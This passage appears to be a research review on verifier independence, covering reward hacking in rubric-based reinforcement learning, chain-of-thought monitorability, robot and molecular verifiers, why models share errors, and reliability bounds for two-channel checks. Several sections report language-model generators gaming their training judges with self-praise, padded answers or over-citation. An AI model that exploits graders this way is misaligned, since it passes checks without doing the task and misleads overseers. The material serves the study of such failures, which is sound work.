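The answers make that less likely to be the whole explanation. Late in training, many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question ran to the length limit. Shared errors are also a poor explanation for a falling score, because an error both judges made would raise both scores. If the judges overrated the same things, the real decline would have been larger than the one Claude measured.

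As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that no single criterion always earns a reward. With about half of the criteria left out, the average score given by Claude, the held-out judge, over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% instead of 28.2% on medical questions and 57.4% instead of 50.4% on science questions. The peak scores hardly changed, so the main benefit was a smaller decline afterwards. But Yang and colleagues also used Claude's scores to recommend how much of the rubric to leave out. A developer who uses a held-out judge to choose among five settings, with one training run each, can no longer treat its score for the winner as fully held out, though the effect is probably small with so few settings.

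### A benchmark that missed the damage

Some held-out evaluations reward the behaviour that a generator learned by exploiting its training judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced such behaviour by adding a bonus to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and training Qwen3-4B on the total. They also tracked the score without the bonus, which showed when the generator began to exploit the bonus. Qwen3.5-27B produced both the bonus and the rest of the score, so the score without the bonus was a reference for detecting the planted bias, not an independent verifier.

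Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested the trained generators on other benchmarks. A generator trained on instruction-following with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for one trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising generator scored 10.5 and the other 8.5. A developer choosing between them by Arena-Hard score would have picked the one that did much worse on the instruction-following test. They suspect that the Arena-Hard judge's preferences partly overlap with the planted bias. The benchmark wasn't always misleading, because a generator trained on health questions with the same bonus did score lower on it.

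The generator seemed to find a bias sooner when the favoured feature appeared more often in good answers early in training. Exploitation began between steps 301 and 478 in the three runs where the feature was least associated with good answers, and between steps 68 and 116 in the other three runs where exploitation occurred. Biases that verifiers share may therefore be easier to exploit. If a feature often accompanies quality in ordinary answers, as length does in many preference datasets, several verifiers can learn to reward it, and a generator can find it early.

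Developers can also reserve part of a generator's output for later checks. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that during training its graders do not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI still reported that monitorability, or how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from that reasoning, fell in GPT-6 Astra.

### Training with an exact answer available

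*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate the true score of every output. The generator, a 4-billion-parameter language model, explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There are 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all and find every minimal reason, a smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are.

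The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for stating the wrong decision or writing too much. Precision is the share of the features cited in the explanation that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation covers.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same generator against the exact score and against several flawed verifiers. The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features settle the decision, and the recall verifier measures only recall. The outcome verifier checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. Another verifier uses an outdated copy of the rules that is missing one rule. The noisy verifier mistakes cited features for uncited ones, or the reverse, for 15% of the features. For the last verifier, a language model, Claude Haiku, reads the explanation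 and identifies the cited features.

The table gives each verifier's score at the end of training and the true score on 96 requests under rules that the generator had not trained on. The generator's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the researchers did two runs, the table gives results from the first.

| Training verifier | Its own score in training | True score on new rules |
|---|---|---|
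| Exact score | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Sufficiency | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Outcome | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Language model | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Outdated rules | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Noisy | 0.515 | 0.678 |

Four verifiers gave perfect scores, but only one of the generators trained on them improved. The verifier with outdated rules gave a low score to one of the best generators. It had underrated good and bad explanations alike, so it still ranked most of them correctly, and training depends mainly on ranking.

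The generators trained for sufficiency and for recall learned to cite almost everything. One explanation cited eight features, only three of which determined the decision. It is perfectly sufficient and its recall is 1, but its precision is 3/8, so its true score is about 0.55.

Using either of these verifiers to check the other would have been useless. They use different formulas but assign a perfect score to exactly the same sets of features. A set settles a decision exactly when it contains a minimal reason, which is also exactly when it has full recall. An engineer who trained on one verifier and held out the other would see near-perfect scores from both while the explanations got worse.

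The noisy verifier did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, but a developer would have noticed it because its own score was low, whereas the sufficiency verifier's was perfect. This is one reason why errors that overrate are more dangerous than errors that underrate. Another is that overrating some bad behaviour rewards the generator for producing it, while underrating good behaviour mostly wastes training.

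Arunkumar and colleagues tried to predict the damage before training. They gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and measured its selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse one. A coin toss has a selection error of 50%. The outcome verifier's was 50.4%, because good and bad explanations can state the same decision, and the sufficiency verifier's was 20.8%. Across 13 training runs, the loss in true score compared with the exact verifier was roughly

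loss = b × selection error × share of training steps with a usable signal,

where b was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate on average and 0.77 for those that underrate. For the same amount of misranking, overrating did about 2.3 times as much damage.

The effects were smaller when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and hardware. The values of b fell to about 0.57 and 0.18, a ratio of 3.2 with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The sufficiency verifier reduced the true score in all ten repeat runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of about 0.2. The loss exceeded two standard errors in seven of those runs. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size, and the researchers could not explain why the results differed between the two experiments.

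Claude Haiku did no measurable harm in its single run. Its selection error of only 9% suggested that it would be safe, although its scores had looked too generous before training and the researchers informally expected the generator to exploit it. The researchers could do this audit because they could calculate the true scores, which was not possible in the language-model studies.

Even an exact score can be misleading if its formula doesn't suit the cases. On 80 decisions made by real access policies, the generator trained for sufficiency still cited nearly every feature. Its average score was 0.779, the highest of any generator, because this formula takes little off for citing everything when many of the features matter. The excess citations were apparent only from the separate figures for precision (0.702) and recall (0.965).

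### Robots

Wan and colleagues could not find the test that would matter most to the warehouse engineers, one that scores a verifier on candidates produced by searching for its mistakes. None of the accuracy figures or training gains in their survey came from such candidates. Developers of individual reward models report that their own models resist exploitation, but no shared benchmark compares how easily different robot verifiers can be exploited. Robotics researchers also have not measured how far a policy can be optimised against a learned verifier before the verifier's score stops reflecting the task.

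A verifier's accuracy on real data might not carry over to a generator's output. The GE-Sim 2.0 paper, which describes a learned simulator, reports one verifier's accuracy on recorded robot video and on video the simulator generated for the same tasks. The two figures differed by eight percentage points, which the paper attributes to visual errors in the generated video. Wan and colleagues audited 13 benchmarks and evaluation systems and found two that used verifiers to judge generated video without measuring the verifiers' errors on it. Neither result involved a search, which could widen the accuracy gap.

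Calibration does not solve the problem either. Conformal prediction adds a margin around a verifier's score, wide enough to contain the true result in, say, 95% of cases. Engineers set the margin using attempts with known outcomes, and the guarantee depends on later attempts coming from the same source. Once a policy trains against the verifier, its attempts come from a different source, so the 95% guarantee no longer applies.

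Wan and colleagues propose nine metrics. Six describe a verifier's performance on ordinary candidates, for example by counting false accepts and false rejections separately. The other three concern optimisation: the transfer ratio, the change in the verifier's error rate over training, and the false accepts that a deliberate search can find. They note that the simulators and training setups needed for the held-out protocol are already public. Because a simulator records where every object ends up, researchers could also check both verifiers against the simulated outcome. That would make the test stronger than the language-model studies that had no answer key, although it would reveal little about errors in the simulator itself.

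### Molecules and proteins

Chemistry has a longer record of scoring designs with held-out verifiers. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, trained a classifier to predict whether a molecule is active against a particular protein, then used several generators to search for molecules that it scored highly. They held out two control classifiers, one trained on the same data with a different random seed and the other trained on a separate half of the data.

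The generators raised the first classifier's score well above both controls' scores. A lower score from the control trained on the same data suggests that a generator exploited quirks of the first classifier itself. A lower score from the other control can also reflect quirks of the training data. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting both.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed this in *Explaining and Avoiding Failure Modes in Goal-Directed Generation of Small Molecules*, arguing that the fault lay with the classifiers rather than the search. They showed that the classifiers disagreed before any optimisation, including about existing molecules that the first classifier scored highly. When they used classifiers that agreed better from the start, the generated molecules scored well on all of them.

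The normal model of selection supports part of this reply. Under that model, the transfer ratio equals the correlation between two verifiers' scores on unselected candidates, so some loss is expected even if the search finds nothing unusual. A fair test therefore compares the gap after optimisation with the gap that ordinary selection would produce. But better agreement between classifiers doesn't show that they are right, because they could be making the same mistakes, and these experiments did not measure the new molecules' activity in a laboratory.

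Protein designers often make the proteins they design. In *Hallucinating Symmetric Protein Assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used AlphaFold2, a network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, to search for amino-acid sequences that it confidently predicted would form symmetrical structures. When they tried to produce the first designs in bacteria, most did not yield usable soluble protein, so a high AlphaFold2 score was a poor predictor of which designs would work.

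They then used a separately trained network, ProteinMPNN, to write new sequences for the same shapes, and many of these did yield soluble protein. The crystal structures of seven designs differed from the predicted shapes by a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. But ProteinMPNN helped by rewriting the sequences, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a held-out verifier rejects bad sequences.

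BindCraft, a method for designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, comes closer to the held-out check. In *One-Shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with BindCraft*, Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025) optimised sequences with a version of AlphaFold2 trained on groups of proteins, then filtered the designs with a version trained on single proteins. Depending on the target, 10% to 100% of the designs they tested in the laboratory bound to it.

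These are measurements of real proteins, so the successes can't be errors shared by the two networks. But the range shows that the same filter can be much more useful on some targets than on others, and the two versions of AlphaFold2 have similar designs and overlapping training data. A success rate among accepted designs also doesn't show how much the filter contributed. To find that out, the researchers would have to make and test a sample of the designs it rejected.

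## Why models share errors, and which checks fail for other reasons

Two separately trained verifiers can share errors because they learned from the same data or the same human raters, started from the same weights, or have similar designs. An engineer choosing a second verifier needs to know which of these causes matter most, because changing the developer removes only some of them. Comparing finished models can't show which matter most. For example, the similar forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini fit each of the three explanations Spiro suggests: overlapping web text, similar training on human feedback, and a common basic architecture.

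*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) attributes the errors that models share to their training data. Four language models from competing companies gave similarly distorted accounts of writing systems, and the paper argues that the models have almost nothing in common except training text from the same web. But all four also learned by predicting text, and their developers probably tuned them on people's judgments. Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more informative about the cause.

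### Overlapping data

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples the two models had in common, from none to all. They compared the models' representations using CKA, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs. With a few exceptions, pairs that shared more examples had more similar representations.

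In another experiment, both networks in a pair saw the same images but learned to label different attributes, such as the shape or the digit. Their representations became more alike as their labels shared more attributes. The labels also became finer, going from eight or ten classes to 800, which may explain part of the increase in similarity.

Models with similar representations can still make different mistakes, so the early adversarial tests on handwritten digits are better evidence about shared errors. In those tests, networks had many more errors in common when they shared training images. Networks with no training images in common still shared errors, because all the images came from one source.

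Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a standard image classifier with dozens of others of similar accuracy. For each pair, they counted the images that only one of the two models got right. The count was lowest when the models differed only in their random start. It rose progressively for pairs that differed in training settings, then architecture, then training objective, then dataset.

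The study's standard classifier, trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, was right 76.5% of the time. ALIGN, a model trained to match web images with text, was right 75.5% of the time. Together they reached 83.4%. The study included only two models with a change of objective alone, and the pairs with the least similar errors tended to differ in both objective and data, so the study can't fully separate those two causes.

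This seems to conflict with the exam results for language models, where changing the developer made little difference. The results probably differ because ALIGN was trained on a different kind of data, whereas rival language-model developers use many of the same sources. Li and colleagues point out that GPT, Llama and PaLM were all trained on Wikipedia, books and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

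Sometimes researchers can identify the misconception that models share. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) examines language models' guesses about regression coefficients, which measure the effect of one variable with the others held fixed. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.957 across 34 coefficients. This figure can be inflated because both errors are measured from the same true coefficient. But the models also shared the mistake of confusing a variable's effect with its overall association with the outcome. Correcting for this mistake lowered the correlations on real datasets with closely related variables, though not in a randomised test. Knight and Leveson's students had similarly shared a misunderstanding of geometry.

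### The same raters and the same starting weights

Human preferences are another common source of training signal. Christian and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with identical preference data, and tracked how differently they ranked words about achievement and relationships. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start, then narrowed and levelled off about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the gap substantially. The choice between two preference datasets made little difference. Reward models built on Qwen, a third base model, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

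Training on people's preferences therefore makes models with different bases more alike. These experiments measured values, not errors. If models also converge on the raters' mistakes, such as favouring long answers, giving two verifiers more of the same preference data could make both more accurate on average but less independent.

The results for reward models with different pretraining seeds suggest that starting weights can matter even when later training differs. But the number of shared weights poorly predicts how alike two systems will be. On language tasks in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), outcomes were most alike when systems shared an unchanged base model and each trained only a new output layer. Retraining 0.08% of the base model's parameters made outcomes about as varied as retraining all of them.

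Models can also acquire one another's habits through distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a form of this that they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer the same animal. They found the effect only when the teacher and student had the same starting point.

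Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning is fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to each layer, and disappeared when they retrained all the parameters. In one test, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training, the share was only 12.9%.

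Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain most shared errors. Visible mistakes can spread more easily, because a student can learn a wrong answer from a teacher with entirely different weights. Wallace's image classifier, for example, learned from another network's mistakes. If two developers both train on text written by a third company's model, their verifiers may have the same errors even if the developers never worked together.

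### Whether large models converge anyway

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a common representation of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly treat the same items as similar. If the hypothesis is right, differences in data and architecture may provide less independence as models improve.

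Two models that represented the warehouse perfectly would make no mistakes, so converging on the truth wouldn't cause shared errors. The hypothesis predicts shared errors only where the common representation is wrong, for example because everyone's data leave out the same things.

The evidence for convergence is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. They estimated the chance level by randomly permuting the data. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trends in global measures, including CKA, largely disappeared after correcting for chance, but larger models still agreed more on which items are each other's nearest neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes the correction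 as a sign that some of the reported convergence may be spurious. Li and colleagues' result is less exposed to this criticism because they varied the overlap in training data while keeping model size the same.

Similar outputs are easier to observe than similar representations. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave language models 100 open-ended requests and measured the similarity of their answers with text embeddings, which represent each answer as a list of numbers. The average similarity between different models was 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or training on other models' text as possible causes, but leave the question open.

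*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three developers for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. That comparison isn't an error, but it shows that models from different companies can share a habit.

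### What a change of developer removes

Models from different developers usually have separate pretraining runs, different starting weights and at least some different preference data, although they share starting weights if both developers adapt the same open model. They still train on much of the same web text, may also train on text from the same third model, and have similar architectures. Some cases are also hard for all models, and *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that accounting for these cases helps reproduce the observed pattern of joint failures.

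In the regression by Kim and colleagues, two Hugging Face models of average accuracy, with different developers and architectures, choose the same wrong option roughly 40% of the time when both are wrong. That is 27 percentage points more than random choice would produce. Sharing both a developer and an architecture adds only about 14 points. Tempting wrong options account for some of the 27 points, but whatever the cause, using models from different developers does not remove that part of the overlap.

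In the warehouse example, hiring a different company to build world model B would not remove the faulty dock sensor's error, because the firm that runs the warehouse supplies the logs.

### Checks that rely on something else

A second check is more likely to catch A's mistakes if it uses a different method. Each kind of check still shares something with the generator or with A, as the table shows.

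| Check | What it may still share | Example of a false accept |
|---|---|---|
| World model B, trained on the same logs | The logs and their gaps | A route over the misplaced dock edge |
| A model that uses laser readings | The definition of a good plan | A safe route that damages the crate |
| A person reviewing the plan | A's predictions, if they are what the person sees | A convincing video of a robot passing through glass |
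| Running a program | The tests and the interpretation of the task | A program that fails only on untested inputs |
| A trial on the real robot | The sensors and the definition of success | A plan that works only on a dry floor |
| A proof checker | The specification and the world model | A valid proof about a dock edge in the wrong place |

Engineers have long used different evidence for different checks so that they don't all fail together. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that nuclear plants often have several protection channels that monitor different physical quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. A faulty thermometer then doesn't affect the pressure reading. This works only if the channels don't depend on the same processing. In 2008, a poor algorithm for removing spikes from one type of sensor data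 caused an Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia. Backup computers would not have helped if they had all received that algorithm's output.

People know things that no model learned from the logs. A warehouse worker may know about the glass partition because she walks past it every day. But if the engineers show her only A's predicted video, she'll see a robot crossing an empty floor. She would be a better check if they gave her the route on a floor plan.

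People are a less independent check on a reward model, because new raters may share the biases that the model learned from earlier raters. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments of each item and found that language-model judges and reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the raters. When raters are divided, one person's disagreement with the model is weak evidence that the model is wrong. An expert who checks a factual claim against a source is a more independent check than someone who says which answer they prefer.

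A language-model judge might make the same mistake about a loop as the model that wrote it, but running the program shows what the loop actually does. The tests are the weak point. If one model writes both the program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both. Stroebl and colleagues also found that a generator that keeps trying until it passes a limited set of tests will sometimes pass with a wrong program.

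A physical trial doesn't rely on the world model, just as laboratory tests of designed proteins don't rely on a model's predictions. But a trial covers only the conditions in which it takes place, and physical trials of the robot are expensive and dangerous, which is why the engineers used B.

### A check that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to combine two checks without assuming that their failures are independent. The idea grew out of the protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The system's main channel ran on about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The second channel was hard-wired and much simpler. Either channel could shut down the reactor.

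A is the complex channel and B is the simple one. A demand is an occasion when the system must act. The probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand is p. B is perfect if it would never fail on a demand, however long it ran, and q is the probability that B is not perfect.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
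2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Imperfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If p and q are known, A's failure on a particular demand provides no information about whether B is imperfect. The probability of both is therefore p × q.

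If p is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

This multiplies different quantities from the similar-looking calculation that Knight and Leveson discredited. Step 2 already allows for the worst possible overlap between the two channels' failures. The only independence in step 3 is between one event and a fixed property of the other channel.

To use the bound, engineers need to know p and q. They can estimate p by testing, down to about one failure in 10,000, if the test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and someone can reliably tell whether each result is correct. It is harder to estimate q, which can be thought of as the share of imperfect programs among all those the same development process might have produced. Littlewood and Rushby suggest values between 0.01 and 0.0001 for simple software that has been extensively analysed,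 but they acknowledge that nobody has experience in assigning such numbers. Passing tests can make it more credible that a program is perfect, though a single failure rules that out.

Uncertainty about p can also be linked to uncertainty about q. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so trust B less too. Suppose the requirements are equally likely to be clear, in which case p is 0.0002 and q is 0.002, or confusing, in which case p is 0.0018 and q is 0.018. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of p × q is 0.0000164, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

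To allow for this, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that some common fault, such as a mistaken requirement, makes both channels fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × q.

With C at 0.00001, the total in their example is about 0.00002. Reducing both p and q to 0.0001 would make pq one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 0.00001. After a certain point, improving the individual channels hardly reduces the total, because most of the remaining risk comes from what they share.

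C can stand for a design mistake, as in a 2005 fuel emergency on an Airbus A340. Two engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps issued the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The designers were wrong about how to tell whether a control computer was healthy, and that mistake disabled both the pumps and the backup.

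### Applying the bound to the warehouse

World model B is a learned simulator, so it almost certainly approves some bad plan. Its q is therefore close to 1 and the bound is close to p, so the argument can't show that B helps. B may still help, but how much depends on how often the two models fail together, which the engineers have to measure.

Selection also changes p. Littlewood and Rushby define p for demands that arise in ordinary operation, but a search in A returns only plans that A approves. A therefore fails on every bad plan the search returns, so p is 1 and the bound is q. A search may also happen to find plans on which an ordinary held-out verifier's false-accept rate is much higher than usual. This can't happen with a perfect checker, because it never accepts a bad plan. If q is 0.01, the chance that the checker is imperfect is at most 1%.

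Retrying doesn't raise this limit either. An ordinary verifier's chance of at least one false accept grows with the number of attempts, but for a possibly perfect checker that chance never exceeds q. This is a strong reason to use a proof checker, which can be simple enough to be plausibly perfect.

But a proof checker can be perfect only at checking the proof, and the proof still depends on A and on a specification that someone wrote. Littlewood and Rushby don't count a valid proof of correctness as perfection, because the specification may be wrong. In their formula, errors in the specification and the world model belong in C.

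C can be large in the warehouse. Suppose A or the specification is wrong for 10% of the plans the search selects, and the proof checker's q is 0.01. Even if every other plan were bad and came with an invalid proof, the bound would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%. A flawless checker would lower it only to 10%.

Adding B doesn't solve this problem if it was trained on the same logs. The logs constrain a model's predictions only for movements like the recorded ones. They contain no full-speed trip down the ramp, so each model's prediction for that trip depends on its design, its random starting point and whatever pattern it extends from ordinary driving. Disagreement between A and B would be a useful warning, but they might agree only because they extend the pattern in the same way, without any evidence from the logs.

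New evidence would help more than another model trained on the logs. The engineers could drive an empty robot slowly towards the partition and record what happens. They could also install a simple monitor that stops the robot whenever a downward-facing laser detects a drop ahead. Littlewood and Rushby recommend this kind of monitor and suggest basing it on the safety of the whole system instead of the detailed requirements of one component. The monitor wouldn't rely on the recorded position of the dock edge, and engineers might be able to prove its software correct, but it could still fail if the laser were faulty.

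Such a monitor would also sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily. Littlewood and Rushby count the harm from these false alarms separately. They suspect that the A340's designers made the warning system ignore the fuel alarm to avoid false alarms.

### Measuring dependence before relying on a check

To measure how much B adds, the engineers need a sample of bad plans that the search in A selected. They run the planner on many jobs without consulting B, find out which winning plans are actually bad, and count how many of those B passes. A has already falsely accepted every plan in this sample, so each one that B passes is a joint false accept.

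Sampling from the search is also efficient. If A passes 5% of ordinary bad plans, the engineers would need about 1,200 of them to find 60 that A passes. If 10% of winning plans are bad, 600 searches would produce 60 bad plans that A passes. More importantly, those 60 are the kind of plan that B will have to judge.

Suppose that B passes 12 of the 60 selected bad plans. Its estimated false-accept rate on selected plans is then 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. If B passes only 5% of ordinary bad plans, the engineers would have expected it to pass three. The difference shows that B is less reliable on selected plans, but it doesn't explain why. The engineers could compare B's false-accept rate on the selected plans with its rate on similar bad plans that A rejects, to tell a shared error from a general weakness on unusual plans.

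If B passes none of the bad plans, its false-accept rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of r, the chance of seeing no false accepts in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. If there are no false accepts in n trials, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. This limit is 5% for 60 bad plans and 1% for 300. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 bad plans, or about 30,000 searches if one winner in ten is bad.

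This calculation requires independent trials. If the planner returns 40 versions of the same route through the partition, they are closer to one trial than to 40. The engineers can reduce this problem by taking one plan from each of many different jobs.

The true outcomes also have to come from a source that doesn't share the models' errors. Labelling the plans with a third world model trained on the same logs would hide the mistakes the engineers are looking for. They could run the plans on a real robot, perhaps with a soft load and a barrier at the edge of the dock, as long as these precautions don't change the result they want to measure. If they retrain B on the bad plans it passed, or change how the planner searches, they need a new sample, because the old one came from a different pairing of planner and verifier.
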